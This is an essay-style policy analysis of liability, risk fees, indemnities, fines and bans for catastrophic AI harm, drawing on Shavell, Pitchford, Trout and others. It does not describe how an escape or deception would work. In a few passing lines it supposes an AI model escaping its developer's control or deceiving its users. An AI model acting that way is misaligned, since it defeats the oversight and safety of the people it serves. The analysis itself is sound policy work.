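Banks can also influence a borrower by refusing a loan or attaching conditions to it. The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 why making banks liable for a borrower's accidents might still reduce the borrower's care. A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges more for the loan. If the accident would bankrupt the borrower, the lender can collect the extra charge only when no accident happens, so the borrower gains less by avoiding one.

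An example from Che and Spier shows the size of the effect. A taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion (a licence to operate) and will earn $200 with it. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. The last row extends their figures to a lender that must pay whatever the owner can't.

| Rule after an accident | Owner's debt to the lender | Owner keeps if no accident happens | Victims receive after an accident |
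|---|---|---|---|
| The lender is repaid before victims | $300 | $200 | $200 |
| Victims are paid before the lender | $333 | $167 | $500 |
| Victims are paid first and the lender covers the rest | $389 | $111 | $1,000 |

An accident costs the owner everything he has in each case. He has $200 to lose under the first rule and only $111 under the last, so the last rule, which pays victims in full, gives him the least reason to drive carefully.

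Pitchford's result depends on the lender being unable to write safety requirements into the loan. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) tests this result using a 1996 federal law that protected lenders from clean-up costs unless they were involved in a borrower's daily affairs. The law made the biggest difference in the south-eastern states covered by one appeals court, which had previously held lenders responsible if they were merely able to influence a borrower.

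Once lenders were safer, pollution there rose by 13.7% relative to the rest of the country, when it should have fallen if Pitchford's effect had dominated. Facilities also became 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Spending on cleaner production fell, while output stayed the same. Air pollution that the clean-up law didn't cover also stayed the same, which makes a general economic cause less likely. Bellon concludes that lenders had been pressing their borrowers to behave better and stopped when they no longer had to pay.

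Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, found a similar pattern after a 2008 court decision made some clean-up duties survive bankruptcy, which left less for creditors. Heavy polluters close to bankruptcy paid more to borrow, as Pitchford would expect, but they also did more to prevent pollution. These creditors could lose only what they had lent, so Bellon's study tests lender liability more directly.

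Pitchford's effect should be small for rare disasters. If lenders had to cover the $900 billion of harm that the $100 billion developer couldn't pay for, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would add about $900 million to what they charged, less than 1% of what the developer has to lose. A bigger problem is that no bank could pay $900 billion either. Careful banks might stop lending, leaving the developer with lenders that have little to lose themselves.

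Even a remote chance of liability can hold up a loan. In March 2026, Japan agreed to help fund new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. But the $40 billion project ran into trouble because its lenders feared having to pay for a meltdown, according to a Financial Times report reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had promised that the lenders wouldn't be liable, but not in writing.

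### Keeping assets out of reach

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. New York taxi owners in the 1990s borrowed against their medallions, worth about $275,000 each, so that lenders would have first claim on them. Owners of large fleets split them among companies that each held two or three medallions. Che and Spier describe a man who was permanently disabled by a taxi in 1992. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

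In the taxi example, the owner needs only $300, but he could borrow $500 against the medallion and its future earnings and pay himself the other $200 immediately. The lender would be safe because it would be repaid before the victims, who would get nothing. Since the owner would already have taken his money out, he would have nothing left to lose if victims sued.

Che and Spier propose letting lenders be repaid before victims only up to a fixed limit, which would be $300 in the example. The owner could still borrow that much cheaply, which preserves his $200 reward for avoiding an accident. He would gain nothing by borrowing more, because lenders repaid after victims would charge him for the money they stood to lose. In their model, this works better than either lender liability or always paying victims first.

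An AI developer could shield its assets in similar ways. Suppose the $100 billion developer sold $60 billion of data centres to a separate company and rented them back. Victims would be no worse off if it kept the cash, but if it paid the cash to shareholders, they could reach only $40 billion, and the developer would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Bankruptcy courts can reverse some payments made by a company that is already insolvent, but they usually can't reverse a dividend that a healthy company paid years before an accident.

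Some cloud providers also invest in the developers that rent their computers, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. Such an investor can earn its return through the developer's monthly computing bills, which are paid long before any victim has a claim. Renting therefore leaves less money for victims, though developers have ordinary business reasons to rent, so it isn't evidence that anyone is dodging liability.

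Higher liability doesn't always push companies towards shielding. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and organizational choice*, found that oil companies used outside contractors less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability. Using a contractor with few assets can limit what an oil company owes, but such a contractor is more likely to cause a spill, and the oil company may still have to pay for part of it. A developer might likewise hesitate to hand a powerful model to a careless subsidiary if courts could still hold the developer responsible.

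Two model bills for American states, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would make that more likely. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would make developers, distributors and businesses that use a defective model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophes, but only on the chain of developers that built the model. If a start-up with $1 billion modified the $100 billion developer's model and caused $50 billion of harm, victims could claim all of it from the larger company if that company's own work was a sufficiently direct cause. Unlike Friedman's rule, neither bill would charge a rival that had nothing to do with the model.

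Both bills would also apply to a parent or other company that controls a developer, but only if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the AI work. They don't count passive investors and lenders as developers, and the catastrophe bill exempts cloud providers that don't shape the model. These limits avoid scaring off people who supply money or computers and know nothing about the risks. But American lenders received similar protection in 1996, and Bellon found that their borrowers polluted more afterward. A large investor that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason to avoid involvement in the developer's safety decisions.

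## Charging for risk before harm occurs

Rivals, shareholders and banks would pay only after a catastrophe, and together they might still not have enough money. A government could instead charge the developer a risk fee in advance, while the company is solvent and the courts still work. The developer would pay this fee for creating the risk, whether or not harm follows.

### A much smaller bill

Damages have to equal the whole harm, h, but a fee only has to equal the expected harm, p(x)h. The developer with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pay a fee of $1 billion, or 1% of its assets. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) notes that a company can often afford a tax on expected harm when it could not pay for the harm itself. Punitive damages for near misses are meant to collect the same sum through the courts, but a fee can be charged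 without waiting for a near miss or for someone to sue.

If the fee replaces liability and falls whenever the developer becomes safer, the developer minimises

x + p(x)h

Society wants to minimise the same sum, so the developer takes efficient care even if it would have little left to pay damages. In the running example, it spends another $230 million on care, which cuts the risk to 0.01% and the fee from $1 billion to $100 million. It owes the fee even if no accident happens. A developer with $1 billion would spend nothing on care if it faced only liability, but it could just afford the $691 million of efficient care and the $100 million fee. A company that couldn't raise $791 million would have to stay out, so the fee also acts as a minimum asset requirement.

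Economists call such a charge a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after A. C. Pigou. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a government needs less information to set one than to set a direct limit on a harmful activity. The government has to estimate the expected harm, but it doesn't have to know what prevention costs, because each company compares that cost with the tax.

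### A government indemnity with a price

Trout proposed in 2024 that the US government indemnify AI developers against catastrophes by paying the damages they owed, and charge them for the risk. Every developer that trained a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of calculations in a training run adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join and pay a fee for each run.

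An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. The government already does something similar for terrorism. It gives insurers a scenario, such as a bomb in a port, and asks what the total losses would be. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, published by AI Frontiers, suggests a similar exercise for AI.

The government would survey independent experts and developers, perhaps once a year, to estimate the probabilities. It might ask how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a set time. The answers would set the fees until the next survey, and a developer that hadn't taken part could not train a new frontier model until then. Trout thinks this would be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer. It would also let a company report how dangerous it thinks a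 model is without revealing how the model works.

### Paying for honest answers

Developers know the most about their own systems, but any risk they admit to could raise their fees. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

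score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose 100 people answer a survey on whether a certain model has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
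|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |

"Yes" wins although most people said no. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes expects 35% of the group to agree, but knows that people who disagree will predict a lower figure. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Someone who believes the answer is no expects the same of "no". Each expects to score best by answering honestly, though one will be wrong. In the full version, respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

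Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list, a third of which were fake. People with no special incentive claimed to recognise 20% of the fakes, and those paid 10 cents for each item they said they recognised claimed 42%. When people paid 10 cents per item also had a chance to win $25 for a high truth-serum score, the figure fell to 14%.

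A larger online test had weaker results. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) asked almost 4,000 people to flip coins in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. People reported 43% tails without the truth serum and 47% with it, so the method removed a little over half of the apparent cheating.

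AI developers would have a large financial incentive to understate the risk. Suppose the government based their fees on the average of 100 answers. A developer that believed the risk was 0.1% but answered zero would lower the average by 0.001 percentage points. For a $1 trillion harm, that would save it $10 million per training run, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout suggests either scaling up the rewards or excluding a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Excluding them would remove the reason to understate the risk, but the developer's answers would still affect its rivals' fees, so it might overstate the risk instead.

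Honesty is also not the only stable outcome, because a lie can score well if most respondents lie in the same direction. In Weaver and Prelec's experiment, people who were paid to exaggerate and had no truth-serum incentive claimed to recognise so many fakes that the formula would have rewarded them for it. Trout would guard against this by making sure that most respondents were independent experts, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, because the method relies on people using their own private knowledge to predict others' answers. Published surveys of AI researchers already make that condition harder to meet.

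In the experiments, people answered questions about things they knew, such as whether they recognised a name. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe in that way, and the truth serum does not penalise an honest mistake that everyone shares.

### Matching money for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on research that helps developers reduce the risk. To encourage developers to fund work that their rivals can copy, he proposes a matching scheme called quadratic finance, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, devised for projects that benefit many people. If contributors give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

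F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If five developers each give $10 million to a project on detecting deception by AI systems, the government adds $200 million, and the project receives $250 million. If one developer gives the whole $50 million, the government adds nothing.

With five equal contributors, an extra dollar from any one of them increases the project's funding by about $5. A developer that receives a fifth of the benefit therefore gains by contributing whenever the research is worth more to the group than it costs. That incentive reflects only the contributors' own benefits, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't developers. The fees are supposed to fill that gap, because a developer that pays for the risk it imposes on the public saves money when research reduces that risk. Fees that were too low would therefore leave the research underfunded as well.

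The scheme could become expensive because the matching money grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors, as *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out. Five developers that each paid the efficient $100 million fee would supply $500 million, and the deception project alone would use 40% of it. Buterin and colleagues describe a version with a limited budget, in which the government pays only a fraction of the full match. Paying half the match would add $100 million to the project instead of $200 million.

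Contributors could also cheat by splitting their gifts. A developer that openly gave $4 million to its own project would attract no public money, but if it secretly split the gift equally among four companies, the project would receive $16 million. To prevent this, the government would have to find out who controlled each contributor.

### When experts differ a hundredfold

The truth serum might get experts to say what they think, but it wouldn't make them agree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, while LeCun and Sutton call such fears overblown. The two expert witnesses in the earlier example put the risk at 0.1% and 0.001%, so the fee on a $1 trillion harm would be $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second.

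Kaplow and Shavell show that the best tax on an uncertain harm equals the harm's expected value. If the two experts are equally credible, the government should average their probabilities and charge $505 million. But very high estimates have a large effect on an average. If 99 people put the risk at 0.001% and one puts it at 10%, that one estimate raises the fee from $10 million to about $1 billion. If the government used the median instead, that person's estimate wouldn't affect the fee, even if he were the only one who had seen the relevant test results. Trout doesn't specify how the government should combine the estimates.

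Mistakes matter more if the government takes over the developer's liability. Shavell finds that when a government combines a tax with liability, injurers should remain fully liable, and the tax should cover only the harm that liability misses. He studied injurers who escape lawsuits, but the same approach suits a developer that cannot pay in full. The developer with $100 billion in assets would stay liable for up to that amount and pay a fee only on the other $900 billion of harm. The table compares this with a full indemnity, ignoring the small effect of fees on the developer's assets.

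| Government's estimate of the risk | Remaining risk if the fee replaces liability | Remaining risk if the developer stays liable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 times too low | 0.1% | 0.053% |
| 100 times too low | 1% | 0.092% |
| 100 times too high | 0.0001% | 0.00011% |

If the developer were fully indemnified and the estimate were 100 times too low, it would leave ten times as much risk as under liability alone. If it stayed liable, even a fee that low would reduce the risk slightly. An estimate 100 times too high would lead the developer to abandon a system worth $1 billion that society would be better off having, because care and fees would come to about $1.25 billion.

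Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that disagreement about risk undermines taxes more generally. In their model, developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe what they believe. A tax charged after harm occurs would do little to deter a developer that doesn't expect any. A fee based on the regulator's estimate of harm avoids that problem if it is due immediately. But if some fees are due later, an optimistic developer may expect future tests to lower them, and so release too much too soon.

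Under the proposal, the regulator would either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. The proposal compares such trials to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A trial could reveal a common fault, but it would probably not reveal whether the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1% or 0.001%.

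### Whether the fee can reward care

The early results in the running example assume that the government can see how careful a developer is. Shavell gives the example of a tax on the amount of oil a tanker carries, which doesn't depend on the strength of the hull or the training of the crew. The tax therefore gives the owner no reason to improve either, whereas liability would if the owner could pay.

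A fee based on compute has the same weakness as one based on the amount of oil, and so does Friedman's formula for dividing damages between rivals. Suppose a fee depended only on compute and the government took over all liability. The developer would then have no financial reason to spend money on care, and the risk would be 10%. The correct fee for that risk would be $100 billion. That fee would prevent the release of any system worth less, including many that would be worth releasing with proper care.

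American nuclear operators once paid indemnity fees of this kind. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, and Trout acknowledges that the only precaution this could have encouraged was building a smaller plant. He refers to individual fees for AI developers, but his sample survey question is only about a model's compute. If fees depended on the average risk of five similar developers, each would save only a fifth of what its precautions were worth to society. With a full indemnity, each would stop reducing its risk at 0.05%, half the risk under liability alone but five times the efficient level.

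To improve, the survey would have to cover each developer's own safeguards, and the independent experts would need enough access to judge them. The developer could also become careless after paying, because the fee is for training the model and many precautions, such as restricting who can use it, come later. Charging again at each major release would help.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has suggested a tax on the chips that train AI systems, according to Gilson (2026). Such a tax would be easier to collect but no better at rewarding care. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that AI taxes could also fund regulators, but list measurement and leakage among the difficulties. Leakage here would mean developers training their models in countries without the tax.

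### Would an indemnity invite bailouts?

Trout argues that the government is already an unpaid insurer because it cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. If the $100 billion developer thinks there is an even chance of a rescue, it expects to lose, on average, only half its assets in a catastrophe, so it will reduce the risk only to 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A fee that rose with the risk would correct for this by charging the developer for the protection it already expects.

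That argument supports the fee more than the indemnity. In a rescue, the government could still wipe out the shareholders, but a full indemnity would pay the victims and leave the company with everything it owned. Keeping the developer liable up to the value of its assets would avoid this. Trout and colleagues favour something closer to that, with private companies bearing the first losses and the government covering the excess. They argue that the government can demand something in return if it commits in advance.

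They also report that the nuclear indemnity has earned the government a modest profit. But no American nuclear accident has yet been large enough to test whether its fees were adequate. The fees for AI wouldn't build up a fund large enough to cover a major disaster, particularly if the government spent them on research. A fee of $100 million on each of a hundred training runs would raise $10 billion, so taxpayers would have to pay nearly all the cost of a $1 trillion disaster.

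Politicians would also face pressure to keep the fees low. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges that a government backstop could absorb larger losses than any private arrangement but is the least politically feasible option in the near term, because no large AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. The MATS page *Cristian Trout*, which describes his research projects, calls predicting losses well enough to charge for them "the critical challenge" in designing such a backstop.

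### When the fee becomes a ban

A developer can pay the fee only if p(x)h is no greater than its assets, y. The largest risk it can pay for is therefore y/h.

| Possible harm | Fee for a 0.1% risk | Largest risk the $100 billion developer could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the US) | $16 billion | 0.6% |
| $80,000 trillion (human extinction) | $80 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |

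The last row again values eight billion lives at $10 million each. The $80 trillion fee is more than two and a half times the yearly output of the United States. No company could pay it, so it would work as a prohibition. In practice, the fee would prevent release at much lower risks too, because a developer won't pay more than its system is worth. If the system would earn $10 billion, the fee would stop its release once the risk of extinction passed one in eight million.

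These figures are illustrative, and valuing extinction this way is disputed. The $10 million figure is meant for small risks to individuals, such as those that safety rules reduce, and it may not make sense to multiply it by everyone alive. The total also leaves out the future people who would never be born, and some philosophers consider that the greatest loss. Jones uses the same value per life to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk. Gilson reports that the best amount averaged just over 8% of national output across Jones's simulations, but was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or spending couldn't reduce it.

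The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value placed on a life. Even at $100,000 per life, the fee for a 0.1% risk of extinction would be $800 billion.

Kaplow and Shavell describe an ordinary legal limit as an extreme tax that is zero up to the limit and too high to pay above it. They usually prefer a tax that rises with the expected harm, because it lets a company exceed the limit when the benefits are large enough. For extinction risk, such a tax is hard to distinguish from a limit. The fee would be $80 million at a risk of one in a billion and $80 billion at one in a million, and no survey of experts could reliably tell those risks apart.

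The fee would still differ from a permanent ban, because a developer could proceed once it had shown the risk was low enough. But the government would have to collect the fee before training began. If a company trained the model without paying, a fine could take no more than the company owned, so the threat of a fine would deter it no more than the threat of damages.

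## Why a ban can deter where damages cannot

A ban on releasing a dangerous AI system can deter a developer that damages would not, because the penalty for breaking the ban doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening. Suppose a release would earn the $100 billion developer $500 million after its costs, with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But the developer expects to lose only $100 million in damages, so it goes ahead. Damages would deter it only if it had at least $500 billion to lose. If the government is certain to fine the developer for the release itself, however, any fine above $500 million is enough.

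Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives an example in which an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Damages, which he pays only if harm occurs, will deter him only if he has at least 500. A fine imposed whenever he commits the act will deter him if he has at least 50. The difference grows as the harm becomes rarer. With a 0.1% chance of harm, he would need 50,000 for damages to deter him, but still only 50 for a fine.

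A fine also requires less precision than a risk fee, because it only has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rule, while a risk fee has to equal the expected harm. Lawmakers must be confident that the act isn't worth its risk, but they don't have to decide whether that risk is 0.1% or 10%. Unlike damages, a fine can deter even a developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

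A ban is the strictest form of safety regulation. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

People usually know more than the state about the risks they create, which favours liability over regulation. A homeowner cutting down a tree knows far more than any official about whether it will land on the neighbour's garage. Under strict liability, the state only has to measure the damage afterwards, while a regulator has to judge in advance which precautions are worth taking. AI developers likewise know more than officials about their own models. But sometimes the state knows more. If it knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the users don't, the threat of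 damages won't make them stop. The state could warn them, but a warning isn't always practical. An intelligence agency that knows how terrorists might misuse a model may be unable to tell the developer without revealing its sources.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on whether victims can trace their injuries to someone. A person hit by a falling tree can usually do so, but someone who develops cancer decades after breathing in a chemical often can't, and a victim of AI-assisted fraud may never learn which model the criminal used. The difficulty of tracing harm favours regulation, as inability to pay does.

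Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes the same point about negligence, which sets a standard of care just as a regulation does. If an activity has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a court examines about one case in a thousand, while a regulator may have to inspect all of them. That would be a strong objection to licensing every business that uses AI, but it matters much less for the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Inspecting five developers at $10 million a year each would cost $50 million a year, while efficient care by a single developer in the running example would remove $900 million of expected harm.

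Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows these four considerations. The law mostly leaves ordinary accidents to liability, but it also regulates hazards such as nuclear plants, drugs and hotel fires. He admits that his explanation is partly conjecture and that interest groups also influence the law. The considerations are therefore more useful for designing new law than for proving that existing law is sensible.

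Regulation seems better suited than damages to catastrophic AI risks, because developers can't pay for the harm, victims may be unable to sue, and inspecting a few companies costs little. A serious drawback is that regulators may know too little to write good rules.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

The law can intervene at different times. A city can fence off a reservoir so that nobody pollutes it, fine a hotel for having no sprinklers before any fire breaks out, or wait for an accident and make the injurer pay. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classifies legal methods by when they intervene, what type of sanction they use, and who enforces them.

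Criminal law often punishes conduct that has not caused harm. Shooting at someone and missing is a crime, and so, in many places, is carrying certain concealed weapons. Shavell explains this partly by the judgment-proof problem. People who commit serious crimes often have little money and a good chance of escaping, so punishing only those who cause harm would deter too few of them.

Shavell adds that the law tends not to punish acts with little expected harm. Someone caught with a concealed pocket knife, for example, may face no penalty. Ordinary carelessness generally leads to legal action only after someone is injured. Most bad driving and icy pavements hurt nobody, and he guesses that suing over all such behaviour would produce at least a thousand times as many cases.

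Whether the state should ban possession or only dangerous use depends partly on how much it can tell from possession. If most people who carry guns will never threaten anyone, it may be better to punish brandishing a gun than carrying one. The case for banning possession is stronger for a nerve agent, because it has almost no innocent private use and the police are unlikely to have time to intervene between its release and the first deaths.

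An AI model that mainly helps people write software looks more like the gun, and a rule against particular uses would preserve most of its value. A model that might escape its developer's control, or that a thief could copy and use to make a biological weapon, is more like the nerve agent. If regulators waited for a forbidden use, it could be too late for anyone to stop the harm.

### When the fine is too small

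A ban enforced only by fines also has a judgment-proof problem. If the developer with $100 billion in assets could gain $300 billion by breaking the ban, a fine that took all its original assets would still leave it $200 billion better off. To deter it, the government would have to take the gain as well.

Even then, the developer might not get caught. Let g be the gain from breaking the ban, y the developer's assets and d the chance that the government catches it. If the government can take the assets but not the gain, the fine deters only if

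d ≥ g / y

If the government can take both, the developer loses y when it is caught and gains g when it isn't, so the condition becomes

d ≥ g / (g + y)

| Gain from breaking the ban | Chance of being caught needed to deter, if the developer keeps the gain | Chance needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 50% |
| $300 billion | No chance is high enough | 75% |
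| $900 billion | No chance is high enough | 90% |

Small companies are harder to deter. Deterring a company with $1 billion in assets that could gain $10 billion by violating a ban would take a 91% chance of catching it, even if it would then forfeit both the gain and all its assets.

Forfeiture also works only if a court can reach the gain. The company may have paid the money to shareholders, or used its forbidden model to build a lead over rivals that no court can undo. If the model gave its owner enough power to defy the government, a court could not enforce forfeiture at all. Seizing the model before the developer can use it avoids these problems by preventing the gain.

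### Injunctions, seizure and prison

Shavell recommends injunctions against companies that could do great harm but have few assets. An injunction is a court order to stop or change an activity. Someone living next to a badly maintained pool of toxic waste could seek one before the pool leaks. An injunction can deter a company even if it couldn't pay for the harm, because a court can jail managers who defy the order.

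Private injunctions work best against dangers that people can see, hear or smell. A neighbour can complain about a vicious dog, but nobody outside an AI company can tell what it is training in a data centre. Public inspectors would have to check for themselves or hear from employees. Shavell suggests paying larger rewards to people who report violations, especially those inside organisations. This seems promising for AI because training an advanced model takes many people, any of whom could report it.

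Physical prevention doesn't depend on anyone's incentives, and it is sometimes cheap. A fence around a reservoir may cost less than guards who catch polluters. But putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive.

Training the largest AI models is closer to the reservoir because it takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity. An inspector can find those buildings, and a government can shut them down or cut off their power. Once training is over, anyone with access could copy the model to other computers, as can happen with open-weight models. A ban on training is therefore easier to enforce physically than a ban on possession. Enforcing it would get harder if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

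Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that prison is useful when the fine needed to deter someone would exceed that person's assets. This is more likely when the person has little money, a large gain to make or a good chance of escaping punishment. Prison costs society far more than a fine, which only moves money from one owner to another, so the law should use the largest fine the person can pay before adding prison.

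A court can imprison the people who run a company, though not the company itself. Suppose an executive would make $1 billion from a forbidden release, but would forfeit that money and go to prison if convicted. If the chance of conviction is 50%, prison deters him only if he considers it at least as bad as losing $1 billion. If the chance is 90%, that threshold falls to about $110 million. For the richest founders, more certain enforcement may therefore matter more than longer sentences.

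Ordinary employees are easier to deter. An engineer who would earn an extra $1 million has much less reason to risk prison, and the executive can't train the model alone. Criminal liability for staff who knowingly take part could stop a project even when nothing would deter its founder. It could also push cautious people out of the industry if the rules were vague, or discourage employees from admitting mistakes.

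Some executives may believe that a worse company will build the system if they don't. The threat of prison might not deter someone who thinks he is saving the world. Arresting him could still prevent the release, if the police act in time and his colleagues don't carry on without him.

### Banning a government from building it

A state is much harder to punish than a company. Its own courts may be unwilling to stop a project it considers vital to national security, and foreign courts usually have no practical way to collect a large fine from it. Officials who order the project may never leave the country, so the threat of prison abroad may do little to deter them.

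Other states can promise to obey the same ban and inspect each other, and they can punish a violator by refusing to sell it chips or cutting off its trade. The severity of these penalties depends on how much the violator trades, not on how much harm it could do. A government that expected advanced AI to give it lasting military superiority might accept years of sanctions. The countries imposing them also lose trade, so each has some reason to leave the sanctions to others.

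A state can also use force, at the risk of war. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in an airstrike in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret. An attack on a data centre could likewise delay a project and make the next one harder to find.

A ban on governments is therefore most likely to hold if each wants to obey it as long as the others do. Inspection can help by showing each government that its rivals aren't cheating. If a government would break the ban even if it expected the others to comply, inspection would reveal the violation but might not stop it.

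### What a ban costs

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that society loses useful systems. In the running example, a release costs society $1.46 billion when the $100 billion developer chooses its own level of care, and $791 million when it takes efficient care. If the system were worth $1.2 billion, releasing it under liability alone would leave society about $260 million worse off. A ban would avoid that loss, but requiring efficient care and allowing the release would leave society about $410 million better off. If the system were worth $5 billion, the ban would be the worst of the three policies.

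The ban looks better when the harm is larger or when nobody knows how to make the system safe. For example, no plausible benefit from one system would justify a 0.1% chance of human extinction.

Regulators will also make some rules too strict and others too lax. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a regulator knows the range of harms that different companies could cause, but not which company could cause which harm. It therefore has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company that poses the average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

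Suppose two $100 billion developers look the same to the regulator, but one could cause $10 billion of harm and the other $1 trillion. With the usual probability function, the best single standard is $622 million of care, although the safer developer should spend only $230 million and the more dangerous one $691 million. Even so, the two developers together cost society less under the standard ($1.44 billion in care and expected harm) than under strict liability ($1.79 billion).

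A ban makes such mistakes more serious, because a company whose activity is banned can't continue it by spending more on safety. Regulators usually reduce the problem by choosing rules that are easy to judge and check. Shavell notes that they require hotels to install sprinklers but don't normally regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. In AI, the computing power used for training is easier to check than whether a model would deceive its users. But a limit on computing power could block a large, harmless model and permit a small, dangerous one.

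A ban also doesn't show the government which risks are worth taking. When a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, or a correct fee for the risk, its willingness to go ahead suggests that the system is worth more than the expected harm. If the developer obeys a ban, the government learns nothing about what the system would have been worth, and it learns less about how dangerous the system was because nobody uses it.

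For this reason, Shavell generally wants governments to rely less on regulation and more on taxes and on fines equal to the harm. His advice is harder to follow for AI catastrophes because no developer could pay such a fine and experts disagree widely about the correct tax.

### Two models of AI regulation

An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, circulated by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in 2023, models these choices for AI. It assumes that nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to other people, and that testing can reveal this. In the model, neither requiring official approval nor requiring tests produces the best outcome alone. But if tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to it, even when developers have limited liability.

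Testing helps with the judgment-proof problem because it can reveal a dangerous system while the developer can still pay for the harm. If the $100 billion developer first gave a system to 1% of its intended users, a flaw that would have caused $1 trillion of harm might cause only $10 billion. Liability could then make the developer careful about the trial, and the regulator could forbid the full release if the trial revealed the flaw.

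A regulator can safely wait for the results of a small trial only if the harm grows with the number of users. If a model could escape its developer's control or help one person make a biological weapon, even a trial with a few users might cause the catastrophe. The regulator would then have to intervene before the trial, and perhaps before training.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster occurs, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back, so part of the damage is irreversible.

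They find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt too quickly. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough to produce the best outcome.

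The case for delaying a system's release is stronger when its harm would be irreversible. Suppose a system would bring society $10 billion a year but has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a year of research would reveal the flaw. Waiting that year costs $10 billion and avoids $20 billion of expected harm. If users could quickly switch the system off and avoid nine-tenths of the harm, waiting would avoid only $2 billion of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

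The model supports temporary limits on dangerous uses more than a permanent ban on the technology. But its case for speeding up later relies on society learning that the technology is safe. Several years without harm would provide little evidence about a danger that appears only when AI systems become much more capable.

### Using liability and regulation together

Liability and regulation can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A fire code makes even a restaurant with almost no assets install sprinklers, but no inspector can check every day whether the staff leave oily rags near the stove. A restaurant with enough money to lose has a reason to remove the rags because it could be sued after a fire. This is why following safety regulations generally doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

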